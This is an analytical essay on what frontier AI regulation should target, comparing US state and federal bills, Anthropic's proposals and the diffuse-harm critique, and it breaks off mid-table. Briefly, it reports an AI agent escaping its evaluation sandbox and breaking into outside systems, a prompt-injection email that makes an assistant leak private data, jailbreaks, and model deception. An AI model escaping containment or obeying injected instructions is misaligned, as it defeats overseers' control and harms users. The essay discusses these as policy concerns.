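# What frontier AI regulation should aim at: misuse, concentration of power and economic disruption

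## What frontier AI regulation is and the harms it has been asked to prevent

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and proposed laws covering the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. These models write text and software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer, and a single model may serve hundreds of millions of people in unrelated occupations. Governments began writing rules for these models in 2023. California and New York have since passed laws, the European Union regulates them through its AI Act, and the US Congress has debated a growing number of bills.

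The people who write frontier AI regulation disagree about its purpose. Some want it to prevent mass-casualty attacks and the loss of human control over models. Others want it to also address fraud and discrimination, lost jobs, or the power that AI may give to whoever controls it. Still others think the larger danger is that regulation will deprive society of AI's benefits.

### What the law regulates

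A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. An influential definition comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by contributors from AI companies, universities and think tanks. Under this definition, a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, is "frontier" if it is highly capable and could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because many of the paper's proposed measures apply before anyone knows what a model can do, so a regulator needs a test that works on a model nobody has examined yet.

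Training compute is such a test. It is the number of additions and multiplications needed to train a model. A company can estimate it before training begins by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text needs about 10²⁶ operations.

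The count is a flawed legal test because it measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. Anderljung and colleagues offered 10²⁶ operations, perhaps more than any developer had used by then, only as a first filter. They expected regulators to refine it, because better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less computation. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal from the company that makes the Claude models, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations and would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic concedes that the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

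Once a model is in scope, a government can intervene at several points. It can require a company to report a large training run, or to assess the risks before starting one. It can make release conditional on tests or, in the strictest proposals, forbid it. It can also regulate downstream use, such as how a bank, hospital or police force uses a model that someone else trained. Some rules apply to the company regardless of what it is training or selling, and cover the security of its computers, outside audits, and protection for employees who report dangers.

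Internal use of a model is easy to overlook. A company can run a model on its own work for months before selling it, or without ever selling it. Tech Policy Press (2026) recounted that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into outside systems, including some at the AI software platform Hugging Face. The agent used two OpenAI models, one of them an internal prototype. A rule that took effect only at release would not have covered that prototype. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the same month, would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

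The choice among these points depends on the harm a legislator wants to prevent. For example, a law on hiring software does little about a stolen model, and a limit on training does not determine whether a bank may use AI to deny a loan.

### Three harms

The first harm in most frontier bills is misuse, and the usual example is a pathogen. Much of what an untrained person would need to make a dangerous virus is practical know-how, and a model that could teach it as a patient expert would make the task easier. This is hard to regulate because the same knowledge speeds up drug discovery. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to a chemical precedent in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules with predicted toxicity as high or higher. Those were predictions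 from a narrow system, and turning one into a weapon would take much more work. Frontier bills usually pair misuse with loss of control, in which a model acts outside the control of its developer or user and can cause harm that nobody intended.

AI systems loyal to one leader or a small group could concentrate power by replacing people who might refuse to cooperate. In one hypothetical case, a head of government expects to lose an election and wants to stay in office anyway. Today that takes the cooperation of soldiers, police and the officials who count the votes, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems that answer only to the leader could do enough of that work, those refusals would no longer be an obstacle. In another hypothetical case, a small group inside a company might escape outside checks in a similar way if its models were far ahead of everyone else's.

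AI can cause economic disruption even when firms use it lawfully and it works as intended. Suppose that within three years most firms hand the work of junior accountants, paralegals and claims handlers to AI agents. People retrain and new kinds of work appear more slowly than that, so many workers would lose their income in the meantime, even if every model passed a safety test.

US frontier bills mostly aim at catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. The FRONTIER Act defines it as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping with a weapon or escaping control. This excludes diffuse harm, which is spread over many people, events or years with no single qualifying incident, though it can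 be larger in total. A cyberattack that destroys $1 billion worth of power stations would count, but a year of AI-assisted fraud that takes $10,000 from each of 100,000 people would not, even though the losses are equal. Mass unemployment would not count either, because it has no single incident and a lost salary is not property damage. A bloodless seizure of power would probably also be excluded.

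### How the stated goal changed, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues gave the goal as public safety, by which they meant preventing significant physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale. They did not think the models then in use could cause harm that severe. Their examples of capabilities that could were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, evading human control, and producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader. Disinformation is not in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk or among the four risks in Anthropic's framework.

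The paper gave three reasons why frontier models needed their own rules. The first was that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Overall performance improves smoothly as compute grows, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, had seemed to appear suddenly, though the paper acknowledged that other researchers disputed this. Users also kept finding new abilities after release, sometimes just by asking a model to reason step by step. A law that lists risky users and sectors in advance will therefore miss some.

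Their second reason was that a developer cannot reliably make a released model safe. Companies trained models to refuse harmful requests, but users found ways around the refusals. An attacker could also hide instructions in an email to make an AI assistant handling the inbox send out the user's private data. Harm often depends on context the developer never sees, since a model that can write a company newsletter can also write propaganda.

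The third reason was proliferation. The most advanced models of the time cost tens of millions of dollars to create and far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than build one. Meta announced its LLaMa model in February 2023 and gave the weights, the trained parameters, only to approved researchers. Within a week users had posted them on public websites. In March a Stanford team adapted LLaMa into an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Much of the argument depends on this reason, since an unexpected capability matters less when the maker can still withdraw the model.

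The authors therefore concluded that government should act during development and after release, not only when a sensitive industry uses a model. They proposed safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what companies were building, and enforcement measures that might include licences. They also warned of overregulation and described frontier rules as one part of a wider policy that should urgently address the harms of existing AI.

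President Joe Biden brought that wider policy together in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which he signed on October 30. Its eight principles covered safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. The order opposed uses of AI that worsen job quality or cause "harmful labor-force disruptions". It also told agencies to address the risk that dominant firms would use their control of chips, computing power and data against competitors.

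The order's reporting duties for large models were much narrower. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, they covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. A cluster of that size running at full theoretical speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. The order stated nearly every goal now in dispute, but its compute thresholds served mostly security.

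California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, went further on catastrophe but did not address the other goals. It targeted "critical harms", including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). It covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ operations to train (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models they directly controlled, and the attorney general could have held them liable for harm (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*).

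Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly to the compute threshold (Newsom, 2024). He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law aimed only at size could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large models, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about where AI was heading, and worried that the bill might harm innovation.

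Anderljung and colleagues had already answered part of this. They deliberately left out narrow models because someone who builds a model to design toxins has a clear intent that more targeted law can address. They also thought that sector-specific rules would leave some of the gravest risks uncovered. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act alone. He listed misinformation, threats to privacy and workforce disruption as current risks, which the legislature had addressed in separate bills. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media.

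The federal goal changed within months. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Officials were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy.

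California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, still address catastrophic risk but are less demanding than SB 1047. They chiefly require large developers to publish how they assess and manage such risks. Anthropic groups them with Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice as transparency rules. A 2025 bill in Congress addressed a wider range of harms. According to Biometric Update, these included loss of control, foreign weaponization and "serious erosions of civil liberties and competition", though the bill too applied only to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

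By mid-2026 some supporters of the transparency laws wanted stronger rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that publication was no longer enough and that governments should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. Its main evidence was that the company's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic would be subject to the rules it proposed. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in June whose provisions included overriding state laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act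 followed in July, as did a bill from Senator Mark Warner to set up testing of frontier models before deployment.

None of this had become federal law by mid-September. Eleven AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

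The table lists the main views on what the rules should aim at. Some proponents appear more than once because they combine several goals, often in separate laws.

| View | What it asks of policy | Who has put it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse and loss of control first | Test, report on and, in some versions, block the most capable models | Anderljung and colleagues; Anthropic; Obernolte and Trahan, in the FRONTIER Act |
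| Diffuse harms as well | Address fraud, bias, disinformation and loss of privacy, often by regulating how people use AI | Biden, in Executive Order 14110; Newsom, through separate bills |
| Economic disruption as a goal | Prepare workers for AI and share its gains | Biden, in Executive Order 14110; Anthropic, in a separate economic framework |
| Concentration of power as a goal | Keep companies and governments that control AI subject to outside checks | Biden, on market power; the sponsors of the 2025 federal bill, on competition and civil liberties |
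| Benefits first | Remove rules that slow development and adoption | Trump, in Executive Order 14179 |

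## The case for regulating catastrophic misuse and loss of control first

The argument for making catastrophe the first target of frontier AI law is that a few harms have features that justify a special law for a few companies, and that most other harms lack at least one of them. People who make this argument rarely deny that AI does other damage. Anthropic, for example, published its proposals on catastrophic risk alongside a separate framework on jobs and income.

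The first reason to prioritize these risks is the kind of harm they could cause. Anthropic (2026) chose the risks in its *Advanced AI Framework* because it thinks frontier models could plausibly soon contribute to harm that is both "severe" and "difficult to reverse". A pathogen is the clearest case. A virus spreads from person to person and evolves, so a small release can cause a large outbreak without further effort by the attacker, and the virus may adapt to the countermeasures developed against it. By contrast, a company that finds its hiring software discriminates has done real harm, but it can switch the software off and compensate the people it rejected.

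These harms also pass through a small number of companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill for focusing on only a handful of developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An online commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, puts the bill's top tier at roughly five companies. A small agency can get to know five companies well, but not every bank, hospital and employer that uses their models. A safeguard at the developer also reaches all of a model's users at once, as long as the developer still controls the weights.

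The last part of the argument is that lawsuits after the event handle these harms badly. Liability deters a company by making it pay for the damage it causes, but a company can pay only what it has. A developer worth $200 billion has no more to lose from causing $5 trillion of damage than from causing $200 billion. Victims would also have to show that a particular model made a difference, which is difficult if the attacker used several models and did library research. Anthropic's framework would still preserve state liability claims, and following the federal rules would not give a developer immunity from them.

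The case also depends on evidence about what models can do, because the arguments so far don't establish how likely these harms are. An extremely severe harm could still be too unlikely to regulate first.

### Anthropic's four risks and the evidence for them

Anthropic's framework would make developers test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. The evidence is stronger for some of these risks than for others.

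The clearest numbers are on cyber operations, where Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Anthropic presents this as both useful to defenders and dangerous, since whoever finds a flaw can either repair it or exploit it. An attacker still has to turn the flaw into a working attack and find an unpatched machine before doing any damage. The number of vulnerabilities is therefore strong evidence of the model's ability but much weaker evidence of how many attacks would succeed.

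How many attacks succeed will depend partly on how fast defenders can work, and the framework implies that they are far too slow. It recommends that governments fund their cybersecurity agencies to handle 10 to 100 times the current volume of reported flaws, each in less than seven days. It also recommends sending engineers to water utilities, school districts, regional hospitals and rural electric cooperatives, which often cannot afford to defend themselves. If a model finds a flaw in software used by both a small water utility and a large bank, the utility may remain exposed long after the bank has fixed its copy.

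Anthropic argues that a model released without safeguards could make biological weapons substantially easier to build, but it offers no measurement of this effect. Researchers could measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. They could give one group of novices a model and another group only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete the same laboratory tasks. Even a large difference would leave some steps untested, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and a way to release the virus. Anthropic's proposals reflect this. They would require companies that make DNA to order to screen the sequences and verify customers who request dangerous ones, which could stop an attacker whom a model had already helped. Anthropic's case for putting biology near the top of the priorities rests more on how bad the worst outcome would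 be than on a measured probability.

There has been at least one public loss-of-control incident, the OpenAI agent's escape in July 2026. It was far from catastrophic, but it influenced the debate in Congress. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responded by seeking new language on containing models and pressing for a committee vote in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

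Unlike the other three risks, automated research and development harms nobody directly, but Anthropic includes it because AI systems that improve AI could accelerate the others. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models helps build a more capable one, perhaps faster than people can check the results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that this must not happen without human oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a policy blueprint that OpenAI published in June, under which a strengthened federal testing centre would measure recursive self-improvement.

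Outsiders have a hard time judging how far this has gone. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, extensive access to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it.

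### How the law defines a catastrophe

A legislator who accepts this case must define "severe" and "difficult to reverse" in terms a court can apply. Two state laws and one House bill do so in nearly the same way. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, and the amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The FRONTIER Act reached the House in July 2026 and went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

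Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
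- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model does one of the things on a short list.

"Storage" covers a model that a company has trained but never released, which matters if the model is stolen. "Materially contribute" means that the model need not be the main cause. A terrorist who grows and releases a pathogen is plainly responsible for the deaths, but the model's help could still count as a material contribution.

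The casualty threshold was once higher in both states. It was more than 100 deaths in an earlier version of SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed set it at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Both states settled on more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. SB 53 includes no explanation for this number, and an attack that injures 51 people is not obviously different in kind from one that injures 49. The threshold mainly excludes ordinary accidents and crimes from the law.

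Property includes intangible property, so destroying a database can count as damage, but a fall in the value of shares does not. If a cyberattack ruins $300 million of equipment at an electricity company and investors then wipe $20 billion off its market value, the damage for legal purposes is $300 million, well below the threshold. Without this rule, investors' reaction could push a much smaller attack over the threshold.

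The House bill differs most from the state laws in its list of things the model must do. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the law, lists three pathways. In the first, the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In the third, it evades the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same list, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states share a definition.

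The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the first pathway and replaces "expert-level" help with help that is not publicly available. This closes a considerable gap in the state laws. A hacker might use a model to write code that destroys $2 billion of power equipment, directing the model at every step. Under the state definition, the attack would fit none of the pathways, however large the damage, because the code is not one of the four kinds of weapon and the model neither acted without human oversight nor escaped anyone's control. Under the House bill, it could count as help with a cyber weapon, though the bill does not define that term. The best evidence of dangerous capability concerns software vulnerabilities that a human attacker could exploit, so the state laws omit one of the more plausible forms of catastrophic misuse.

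Under all three texts, a developer is not responsible for information that anyone could find elsewhere in a substantially similar form. The other source cannot be a foundation model, so a company cannot defend itself by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. Harder cases will arise when a model collects scattered facts from 50 public papers, corrects the errors and arranges the result as a working procedure. A court would have to decide whether that procedure, which was not itself public, is similar enough to the published facts.

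The definitions also exclude lawful federal government activity and harm caused by a model in combination with other software when the model did not materially contribute. California's legislators added several of these exemptions late in the process. A second California State Assembly analysis lists the exemptions for public information, lost equity value and lawful federal activity among changes that narrowed the bill.

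### Four test cases

The table applies the House definition to four hypothetical cases, assuming that the models involved are large enough to fall under the bill.

| Case | Harm above the line? | Single incident? | Listed pathway? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills thousands | Yes | Yes, the release | Yes, if the model gave help that was not publicly available | Yes |
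| A fraud wave costs $2 billion over thousands of incidents | Only in total | No | Only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight | No |
| Employers lay off 100,000 people and use AI instead | No, lost wages are not property damage | No | No | No |
| A federal agency lawfully uses AI for surveillance | No, in the ordinary case | No | No, and an exclusion also applies | No |

The pathogen fits the definition easily because the definition was written for cases like it. The assumption about the model still matters, because the bill covers only foundation models, which must be trained on broad data and designed for general output. A tool that a laboratory trained only on genetic sequences would probably fall outside the bill, however dangerous it was.

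The bill lists theft "by false pretense" among the crimes a model might commit, so a large enough fraud could count as a catastrophe. The fraud wave does not qualify because no single incident passes $1 billion. If one autonomous agent had run the entire campaign from one instruction, a lawyer could argue that the thousands of thefts were a single incident, since none of the three texts defines the word. If criminals had supervised the model and chosen its victims, the fraud would also fail the requirement that the model act without human supervision. Deleting the single-incident rule would still leave most AI-assisted fraud outside the law.

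Layoffs are much further from being covered. If 100,000 people each lose a salary of $60,000, they lose $6 billion in a year, six times the $1 billion damage threshold. But lost pay is not property damage, an employer who lawfully ends a job has not stolen anything, and the model has only done the work its owner gave it. A legislature that wanted to address this harm would need a different law, because changing the thresholds would not make this one cover layoffs.

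Surveillance would not qualify even without the federal exclusion, because watching people does not in itself injure them or destroy their property. This also applies to surveillance by city police, which the exclusion does not mention. The exclusion matters more for lawful federal actions that cause physical damage, such as a military cyber operation against a power station.

Supporters of a narrow law can accept all four results. Fraud is already a crime, employment law governs dismissals, and the Constitution limits government searches. Supporters claim only that no existing body of law prepares a country for the first case. People who favour broader regulation disagree with them about whether existing law handles the other three.

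### What developers would have to do

The three texts attach similar duties to the definition. They differ mainly in how soon a company must report an incident to the government and whether anyone outside the company has to check its work.

| | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | The same | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
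| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day for breaking these duties; $10 million per violation per day for violating an emergency order |

A safety framework is a company's written procedure for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. It has to explain which capabilities the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, how it protects the model's weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The state laws largely leave the content to the company and then penalise it for breaking its own rules. This gives the company a reason to make vague commitments, which are easier to keep. The FRONTIER Act would reduce the problem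 by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

Somebody also has to find out whether the company kept its promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers in some detail, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees who deal with these risks. But these protections help only if an employee notices a problem and is willing to report it.

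The House bill also relies on auditors. They could not have a financial interest in the developer, their pay could not depend on the result, and they would see unredacted records. Each year, they would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. For the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a government-licensed evaluator would also assess whether the framework is good enough, which involves weighing a model's benefits against its risks. The evaluator would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer therefore could not withhold the findings from officials the way Anthropic withheld METR's evidence from the public, though the public might still see little of them.

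Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape like the one in July, in which nobody was hurt, would not need to be reported on that ground, though it might qualify if the model had deceived its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. The FRONTIER Act removes the injury condition, so any loss of control of a frontier model would have to be reported within 72 hours. Regulators would then learn of escapes that injure nobody, which are the kind of warning they would most like to have. On this point the bill is stricter than Anthropic's proposal, which keeps the injury condition and allows 15 days.

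All three texts also cover models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must normally send the government a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. But none of the definitions lists automated research and development as a pathway, so a company would have to consider it only insofar as it could lead to one of the listed harms.

### Which models and companies to cover

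Every duty above depends on whether a company has trained a frontier model, which all three texts define as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks.

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less computing power than the legal threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the statement that many used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figures include the later stages of training, which makes them comparable with the threshold. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might still have exceeded it.

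If Nesov is right, Anthropic would be a frontier developer, but many of its models would not be frontier models. The FRONTIER Act requires a company's safety framework to cover each of its frontier models, and it requires a transparency report only when the company releases or substantially changes one. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would need neither, even if it were more capable than an older model above the Act's compute threshold. If none of Anthropic's models had crossed that threshold, none of these duties would apply to the company.

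The bill makes this difficult to correct. It requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account, but it only lets the Under Secretary raise the number. Better algorithms generally reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which calls for a lower threshold. If efficiency tripled every year, a capability that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to match unless Congress passed a new law.

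Officials may also need to raise the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies may train models above 10²⁶ operations that are no longer near the frontier, and a fixed threshold would cover them. Letting officials move it in either direction would address both problems. California comes closer to this. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, though only the legislature can change them. SB 53 also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

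Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵, and the framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year. The lower threshold delays the problem but will become outdated in the same way. Measuring capability directly would be better in principle. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan supports shared measures but points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different capabilities. A regulator would also learn the loss only after much of the training was finished, whereas a company can estimate compute in advance.

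Another response is to base coverage mainly on the company rather than the individual model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should apply to the largest developers, for example those that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development. This suits many of the duties, because good security protects all of a company's models and a risky internal experiment may involve a model that nobody intends to sell. It would also make the 10²⁶ problem much less serious, because a company spending billions on AI would be covered whether its best model used 8 × 10²⁵ operations or twice that.

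Existing law already covers some risks from models below the compute threshold. SB 53's whistleblower provisions apply to employees of frontier developers, but they define catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, regardless of the compute used to train it. Once a company has trained one model above the threshold, the law also protects employees who report a danger from a smaller one. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also see spending as a sensible test. A press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says that tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development lets smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape. But the bill applies its spending test only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold.

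Financial tests also have gaps. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticised an earlier draft of the House bill because a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train frontier models without any obligations under it. The introduced bill partly fixes this by requiring transparency reports and incident reporting from every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. But it requires a safety framework and an annual audit only from developers that have more than $50 million in revenue and have also spent $1 billion over three years. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on training but had not yet sold anything would be exempt from both requirements.

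A small company that cheaply builds a dangerous model would fall outside a spending test and perhaps a compute threshold. Lowering either test far enough to catch it would extend the rules from a handful of companies to many harmless developers. Anthropic's framework deals with this possibility mainly through societal resilience, such as DNA screening, disease surveillance, stockpiled respirators and faster software repairs. These measures work regardless of who trained the model, and the biological ones would also help against natural outbreaks. Many take years to build, so Anthropic wants governments to start now, while the most capable models still come from a few developers.

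## The case for covering diffuse harms as well

US frontier laws and bills exclude harm that builds up across many people, however large the total. If a chatbot with 500 million users gave medical advice that seriously injured one user in a million each year, the 500 injuries would not count as a catastrophe.

Critics of narrow laws think most of the harm AI does is diffuse. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for US policymakers, sorts AI harms into six groups: false information, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. It puts California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act under security threats, and neither law does much about the other five groups.

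Some evidence of scale comes from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a Chinese-led expert report for the World Internet Conference. The monitor gathers these from news stories, so part of the rise may come from journalists writing more about AI.

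A count like this can't show which harms matter most. If an engineered pandemic had a 1% chance of killing ten million people over the next decade, the expected toll would be 100,000, which might exceed all the deaths from smaller AI incidents in the same period. A law aimed at single catastrophes misses most of the harm AI has done so far, but whether that will remain true depends on probabilities that nobody knows well.

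### Gradual harm as a route to catastrophe

Some critics go further and argue that diffuse harms can end in catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which an advanced system causes an abrupt disaster, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society's institutions and make each other worse. Eventually a shock that the society could once have absorbed causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh's scenario combines manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, lost trust, economic instability and violations of rights.

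For example, if years of convincing fakes have led people to ignore official announcements, fewer of them will follow advice to stay at home during an epidemic, and the same virus will kill more people. Finance offers a less speculative example. Qiao and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the Financial Stability Board, an international body, that generative AI depends on a small number of suppliers of chips, cloud services and pretrained models. Adopting one of these models is an ordinary business decision for a bank, but if hundreds of banks use the same supplier for core work, one outage could stop them all at once.

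If Kasirzadeh is right, even people who care only about catastrophe have a reason to regulate diffuse harms. But the argument is hard to test, because nobody knows how much erosion a society can take before it becomes fragile. Societies also adapt. People learn to doubt videos, and banks can hire a second supplier. The argument also gives legislators little help in choosing what to regulate, since almost any social problem could be part of the accumulation. Qiao and colleagues judge that AI's gradual effects on work, education and independent thought currently do limited harm, and they recommend long-term monitoring and early adjustment for such effects.

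### Remedies for people already harmed

The remaining argument is about fairness to people who need help now. When the law waits for harm and then allows lawsuits, the victims bear the loss first. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this works badly for groups whose individual losses are too small to justify going to court. For example, if a lender's software wrongly charged someone $300, a lawyer would cost them more than that. If the software made the same mistake 100,000 times, the lender would have taken $30 million and might never face a claim.

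A public authority can sue on behalf of people in this position. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

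Even if every allegation is true, these harms would not count as a catastrophe under the US definitions. Supporters of a narrow frontier law could reply that it doesn't need to cover them, because the states were able to sue without a frontier law. The central allegation, that a company misdescribed its product, is a standard consumer protection claim.

The suits also show the limits of relying on older law, because the states sued after the alleged injuries and still have to prove them. Psychological harm is especially hard to prove, according to the Institute for Law & AI, because many things affect a person's mental health and often only the company controls the data on how people used its product. A preventive rule could require companies to measure these effects and share the results before anyone has to sue.

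### How the EU AI Act covers both kinds of harm

The European Union's AI Act is meant to cover both catastrophic and diffuse harms, with different rules for each. *Transparency, copyright, security*, by the law firm Kennedys, describes a tiered system, from prohibitions through strict requirements for high-risk uses to lighter transparency duties. General-purpose models have separate rules, with extra duties for the most advanced.

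| Part of the Act | What it covers | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
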